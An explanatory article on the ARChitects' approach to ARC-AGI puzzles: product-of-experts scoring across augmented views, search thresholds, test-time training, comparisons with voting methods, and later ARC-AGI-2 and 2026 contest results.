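The product picks out about 94% of the right answers that the search finds at T = 9%, and about 86% at T = 0.5%. The search finds 30 more right answers at the lower threshold, but they raise the number of solved tasks by less than one. These extra answers had a probability below 9% in every view the search tried, so their products tend to be low too. The search also returns about nine times as many candidates as at 9%, so there are more wrong answers to confuse them with.

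Scoring also takes time, because with 9.3 candidates and 16 views the model has to evaluate about 149 grids per task. Scoring all 400 tasks on one RTX 4090 takes about five and a half hours, estimated by subtracting training and search from the total running time. At T = 0.5%, the same calculation gives about 48 hours. Better coverage therefore helps the team little without a better way to choose among the candidates.

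### Sudoku

Franzen and colleagues also tried the method on Sudoku. They took the smaller Llama model, already fine-tuned on ARC puzzles, and trained it further on 128,000 Sudokus. Because every Sudoku has the same rules, they skipped test-time training. They lowered the threshold to 1%, since the task is harder for the model, and allowed only one guess.

The system solved 53% of 1,000 new puzzles. Choosing candidates by the product of experts gave the right answer every time the search had found it, while choosing the candidate with the highest probability in the search did substantially worse. The system failed on the other 47% of puzzles because the search had not found the solution. The ARChitects cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading language models solved less than 3%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because that benchmark consists of Sudoku variants.

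Sudoku suits the method because a completed grid is easy to check. A wrong grid must repeat a digit in some row, column or box, or change a given digit. The model may still produce a wrong grid with high confidence, because an early mistake can leave it with no legal way to continue, and it still has to write a digit. Another view presents the cells in a different order, so the model may reach the conflict while it still has a legal alternative. It would then give the illegal digit a very low probability, and one such view is enough to rule out the candidate.

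ARC puzzles have no such built-in check. In the grey-cell puzzle, an answer with two of the colours consistently swapped is as tidy as the right one, so the model can reject it only if it has inferred the rule from the examples. The perfect selection rate on Sudoku is therefore weak evidence of how reliably the model can judge ARC answers. It is also of limited practical use, since a few lines of ordinary code can check a Sudoku with certainty.

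### Voting across views

MindsAI also used different views, but chose its answers by voting. Cole and Osman call the procedure AIRV, for augment, inference, reverse augmentation and vote. The program rotates or reflects the puzzle, has the model predict an answer, and returns the answer to the original orientation. It repeats this for several views and normally chooses the most common answer. Akyürek and colleagues also used voting, in more than one stage, to combine greedy answers from several transformed versions of a task.

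Cole and Osman argue that voting works because a puzzle has many wrong answers but only one right one, so a reasonably good model's errors should differ from one another while its correct answers match. They compare this with AlphaCode, a system that writes many computer programs, groups similar ones together and takes the largest group as the most likely to be correct.

On the private evaluation set, AIRV raised the score of MindsAI's fully trained base model from 5% to 13%, and adding test-time training raised it to 39%. A larger model with less training went from 10% to 18% and then to 26%. These figures don't isolate the effect of voting, because the AIRV runs also used beam search. Cole and Osman also give no result for test-time training without AIRV.

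A vote counts only the answer the model produced in each view. The product also uses the probabilities of answers that came second or third, and it heavily penalises an answer to which the model gives a near-zero probability in any view. In the four-view example above, the wrong answer would win the vote because it is the most probable answer in the first three views. However, voting takes less compute, since the model doesn't have to evaluate every candidate again in every view, and it is less vulnerable to one very bad view.

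Nobody has compared AIRV directly with the product on the same model. The closest evidence comes from a rule the ARChitects used before they adopted scoring. It chose the candidate whose cells best matched those of the other candidates, so, like AIRV, it rewarded agreement among the model's answers. With the larger model, this rule solved 66 of the 100 held-out tasks, while the product solved 72.5.

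## Results on ARC-AGI and the dispute over what they show

### What each part added

The ICML version solved 286.5 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, or 71.6%. Franzen and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and measured two-guess accuracy after each step:

| Stage | Llama, 3B | Minitron, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, two random samples | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| + test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
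| + one sample from each of 16 views | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| + product scoring | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + depth-first search, T = 9% | 61.4% | 71.6% |

In the third row, the program submits the two samples to which the model gave the highest probabilities.

For the larger model, test-time training and the 16 views account for 44 of the 53 points gained. The product adds about five more and the search four, but these two figures depend on the order in which the steps are added. With the search but without the product, ranking candidates by their highest probability in any scoring view gives 63.5%, only one point above the third row. Replacing that rule with the product adds eight points. The search finds right answers that a simple rule can't pick out, so it adds little without the product. The team reports no run of the full procedure without test-time training, so how much that training contributes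 to the finished system is unknown.

With the same settings, the larger model solved 73.3% of ConceptARC. Franzen and colleagues cite this as evidence that they hadn't overfitted to Chollet's puzzles. The check is fair because the ICML model, unlike the contest model, was not trained on ConceptARC. But ConceptARC has the same format and draws on similar basic concepts, so the result provides little evidence about reasoning outside grid puzzles.

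### People, o3 and the cost of a puzzle

The best earlier result from an open system on the public evaluation set was 62.8%, which Akyürek and colleagues reached by combining their test-time training with Li and colleagues' models. The ARChitects' system beat that result and the human average of 60.2%. However, its model was trained on about 480,000 generated puzzles, and under Chollet's definition of intelligence, this training counts against it.

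OpenAI's o3, a commercial reasoning model, scored 82.8% on the same set at about $17 per task. Franzen and colleagues estimate that their method cost 1.9 cents per task. Training, search and scoring for all 400 tasks took 20 hours and 50 minutes on one RTX 4090, which comes to $7.50 at their assumed price of 36 cents an hour.

The two-cent figure excludes the initial fine-tuning, which took 98 hours on an H100. At $2.50 an hour, that would add $245, or about 61 cents for each of the 400 tasks. The figure for o3 also excludes training, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, o3 is a general model whose training also serves other uses, while the ARChitects' fine-tuned model is useful only for grid puzzles.

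### Why the contest score was lower

The contest entry scored 53.5% on the private set with a different model and a lighter procedure. It shared one adapter among many tasks and scored candidates in eight views instead of 16. It also used a threshold of 17%, according to the team's account of its 2025 work, which Lambda published. All of this probably lowered the score somewhat.

The difference in puzzles may matter more. In 2024 a close relative of the contest model solved 72.5 of the 100 held-out public evaluation tasks, which is close to the ICML result of 71.6% and far above the contest score of 53.5%. Kaggle's time limit may explain part of this gap too. Training on the other 300 public tasks may also explain part of it, if those tasks were more like the 100 held-out tasks than like the private ones. Still, it would be a mistake to credit the whole difference between the contest and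 ICML scores to improvements in the method.

### Hidden ability or new learning

Franzen and colleagues read their results as support for their view that the model already had the abilities and only poor conditions hid them. The last three steps in the table fit this view well, since they raise accuracy from 44.5% to 71.6% without further training, only by presenting each puzzle to the model in more ways and making better use of its outputs. The coverage figures also fit. With the threshold at 0.5%, the candidates include the right answer for 83.5% of tasks, so the model often gives a right answer some probability even when it gives another answer a higher one.

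The rise from 18.3% to 44.5% is harder to interpret because test-time training changes the model. Supporters of the latent-ability view can argue that 64 short training steps on a few examples are too few to teach much, so they must mostly bring out abilities the model already had. But the model that scored 18.3% had already been fine-tuned on grid puzzles. The table has no score for the model as Nvidia released it, so readers can't tell from it how much of the ability came from ordinary pretraining on text.

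Networks that never trained on text are a better test of this. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which describes a tiny network that repeatedly revises its answer and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, a method with no pretraining, solved between 20% and 34%. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated the grids as pictures and trained an image model from scratch on ARC data alone, again with test-time training on each new puzzle. Language models may still have useful hidden abilities, but these results show that a system can solve many of the puzzles without them, which weakens the inference from a high score to an ability acquired from text.

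Chollet and ARC Prize argue that a model with fixed weights mostly reapplies what it learned in training, and that progress came when systems began to adapt to each new task. The best evidence for this in the ARChitects' results is the 26-point gain from test-time training, which was the largest single gain for both models. ARC Prize later called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", meaning that the best systems improved their answer to a task step by step, guided by a feedback signal.

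The organisers also have doubts about ARC-AGI-1 itself. There is a risk of overfitting, and methods that involve hardly any learning can solve some of its puzzles. In 2020, Johan Wind's hand-built program search reached 39% with three guesses per task. A score in the fifties or even the seventies therefore includes many tasks that require little abstraction.

### Answers without rules

A sceptic can object that the developers did some of the abstracting themselves. They built in the rule that a rotated or recoloured puzzle is still the same puzzle. The model never fully learned this, since under greedy sampling it gives many different answers to transformed versions of the same puzzle. How well it solves a puzzle depends on the layout, though people might also find some puzzles harder upside down.

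The system also never states a rule, so nobody can check which one it followed. For example, the two rules that fit the grey-cell puzzle give the same answer on a three-by-three test input and differ only on wider grids. Scoring the answer in more views can't tell them apart, because rotating or recolouring a grid never changes its proportions or adds objects. The product score measures whether an answer remains probable when the same puzzle looks different. A single right answer can't show whether the model could apply the rule to a new kind of input.

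The ICML model's answers aren't memorised. Before test-time training, the model had been trained only on the rules of the training tasks, so it must be learning something general from the new examples, though nobody can say exactly what.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, as Franzen and colleagues summarise them, induction (writing explicit rules) solved 38% of the tasks, transduction solved 43%, and a combination solved 56.75%. Writing explicit rules was therefore not simply the better alternative, and the gain from combining the two suggests that transduction is more than a poor imitation of rule-finding.

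### The same method on harder puzzles

In 2025 ARC Prize moved its contest to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. The ARChitects first tried to get the best results they could with their existing method. They started from the model from their late 56.5% run in 2024 and trained a separate adapter for each task.

The team also made the search about 4.7 times faster by using a simple rule to guess the next 16 to 32 tokens, which the model checks in one pass instead of producing them one by one. This let the team lower the threshold T from 17% to 7%. Scoring became 5.8 times faster because the program processes the examples and test input only once per view and reuses the result for every candidate. With the time saved, they raised the number of scoring views from eight to 32.

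The improved system briefly led the contest in July and reached 16.94% on the public leaderboard in August. This was less than a third of the team's ARC-AGI-1 contest score, even though the system used a better model, a deeper search and four times as many scoring views.

The team attributes the model's failures to two weaknesses. First, the model had never learned to revise an initial guess, so it couldn't try out several solutions on puzzles that call for trial and error. Product scoring made up for this only indirectly, by rejecting bad guesses afterwards. Second, the model wrote each grid cell by cell, and the augmentations were too limited to compensate. It had particular trouble with diagonal lines and with simulating a process across the grid until it ends.

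The trouble with diagonals makes sense given the views the team used. A quarter turn changes a vertical line into a horizontal one, which the model can write as a run of neighbouring tokens. None of the eight symmetries of a square makes a diagonal horizontal, so in every view the model has to place the line one cell at a time, row after row. The 32 views are therefore likely to share the same weakness, which the product can't correct.

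### A model that revises its guesses

For its final entry, the team switched to LLaDA-8B, a masked-diffusion model. It starts with every cell of the grid hidden, predicts all the cells at once, and can then change any cell based on the others, including ones further down the grid. The team also gave the model a two-dimensional position encoding that covers several directions besides horizontal and vertical.

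The most important addition was a way to refine a guess. The program feeds the model's output back in as its next input and adds the signal for a hidden cell at every position. The model appears to treat this signal as marking a cell that needs improvement. The program runs 102 of these steps, each in a new random view of the puzzle, and submits the two grids that came up most often.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, describes this entry as using "perspective-based scoring", while the team says it counted visits to each grid. The two descriptions are compatible, since a grid visited often has looked plausible in many views. But the count is closer to MindsAI's voting than to the product of experts, because a grid that looks very unlikely in one view loses only one visit and can still win.

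The new system scored 21.67% on the public leaderboard, compared with 16.94% for the old one. It came second in the final ranking with 16.53%, but that score is not directly comparable with the old system's 16.94% because the final ranking uses a different hidden set. The public scores suggest a real gain, although the team also had 16 H100 processors for the last two weeks and says that its scores rose most when it scaled up training.

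The entry was also unfinished. The team discovered the refinement trick five days before the deadline, too late to train the model on its own guesses. A second model had to predict the size of the output grid and got it right only about 85% of the time. When given the correct size, the system solved about 30.5% of the team's evaluation tasks, so the two models together should have reached about 26%. The team takes the lower leaderboard score as a sign of some overfitting to those tasks.

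### NVARC and the results of 2026

NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won in 2025 with 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that its entry built on the ARChitects' 2024 system and relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. Nvidia attributes the win to synthetic data, test-time training and careful engineering, with a model of only four billion parameters. ARC Prize adds that the entry included parts of Jolicoeur-Martineau's tiny network. The 2024 design could thus do considerably better on ARC-AGI-2 than the ARChitects had managed, and training data probably made much of the difference. They had also tried to generate new puzzles, but only about one in 50 to 100 was any good, and the 150 they kept didn't help enough for them to continue.

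Explicit rules had mixed success on the new set. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of getting language models to write programs, which ended with a score of 1.67%. Case and Danger did much better in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) with a program search that uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. Combined with NVARC's system, it reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC's own score of 24.03% comes from a different hidden set, so the exact gain is uncertain. The result still fits Li and colleagues' finding that the two approaches solve different puzzles.

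Scoring answers from several views also remained in use. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that combines an answer's likelihoods across augmented versions of the task. The augmentations include the usual symmetries and different orders of reading the cells. This partly addresses the ARChitects' complaint that their own views were too similar.

ARC Prize announced the results of the 2026 contest on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set and that three other teams also passed 85%. All the winning systems are open source and run offline. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but it is not yet clear whether any winner scores its candidates from several views. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69%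 on the public leaderboard, more than twice the best score of the ARChitects' eight-billion-parameter autoregressive model there. This result is further evidence that solving these puzzles doesn't require training on large amounts of text.

Commercial models, which don't have to meet the contest's limits, score even higher. ARC Prize's *Results* page for November 2026 lists a best score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, shared by several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, from OpenAI's GPT-6.2. A smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, whose name indicates 27 billion parameters, scores 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

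*ARC Prize 2025* argues that reasoning models do well mainly where their training has covered the relevant knowledge. That training may now include a great deal of ARC-style material, which is a reason for caution about such scores. The scores do bear on the ARChitects' diagnosis, though. Today's leading language models generally still write one token at a time, but they can first work through a puzzle in text, trying ideas and dropping those that fail. The ARChitects' model had to commit to the first cell immediately. Its difficulties may have come less from writing in sequence than from having no chance to work through the puzzle first.
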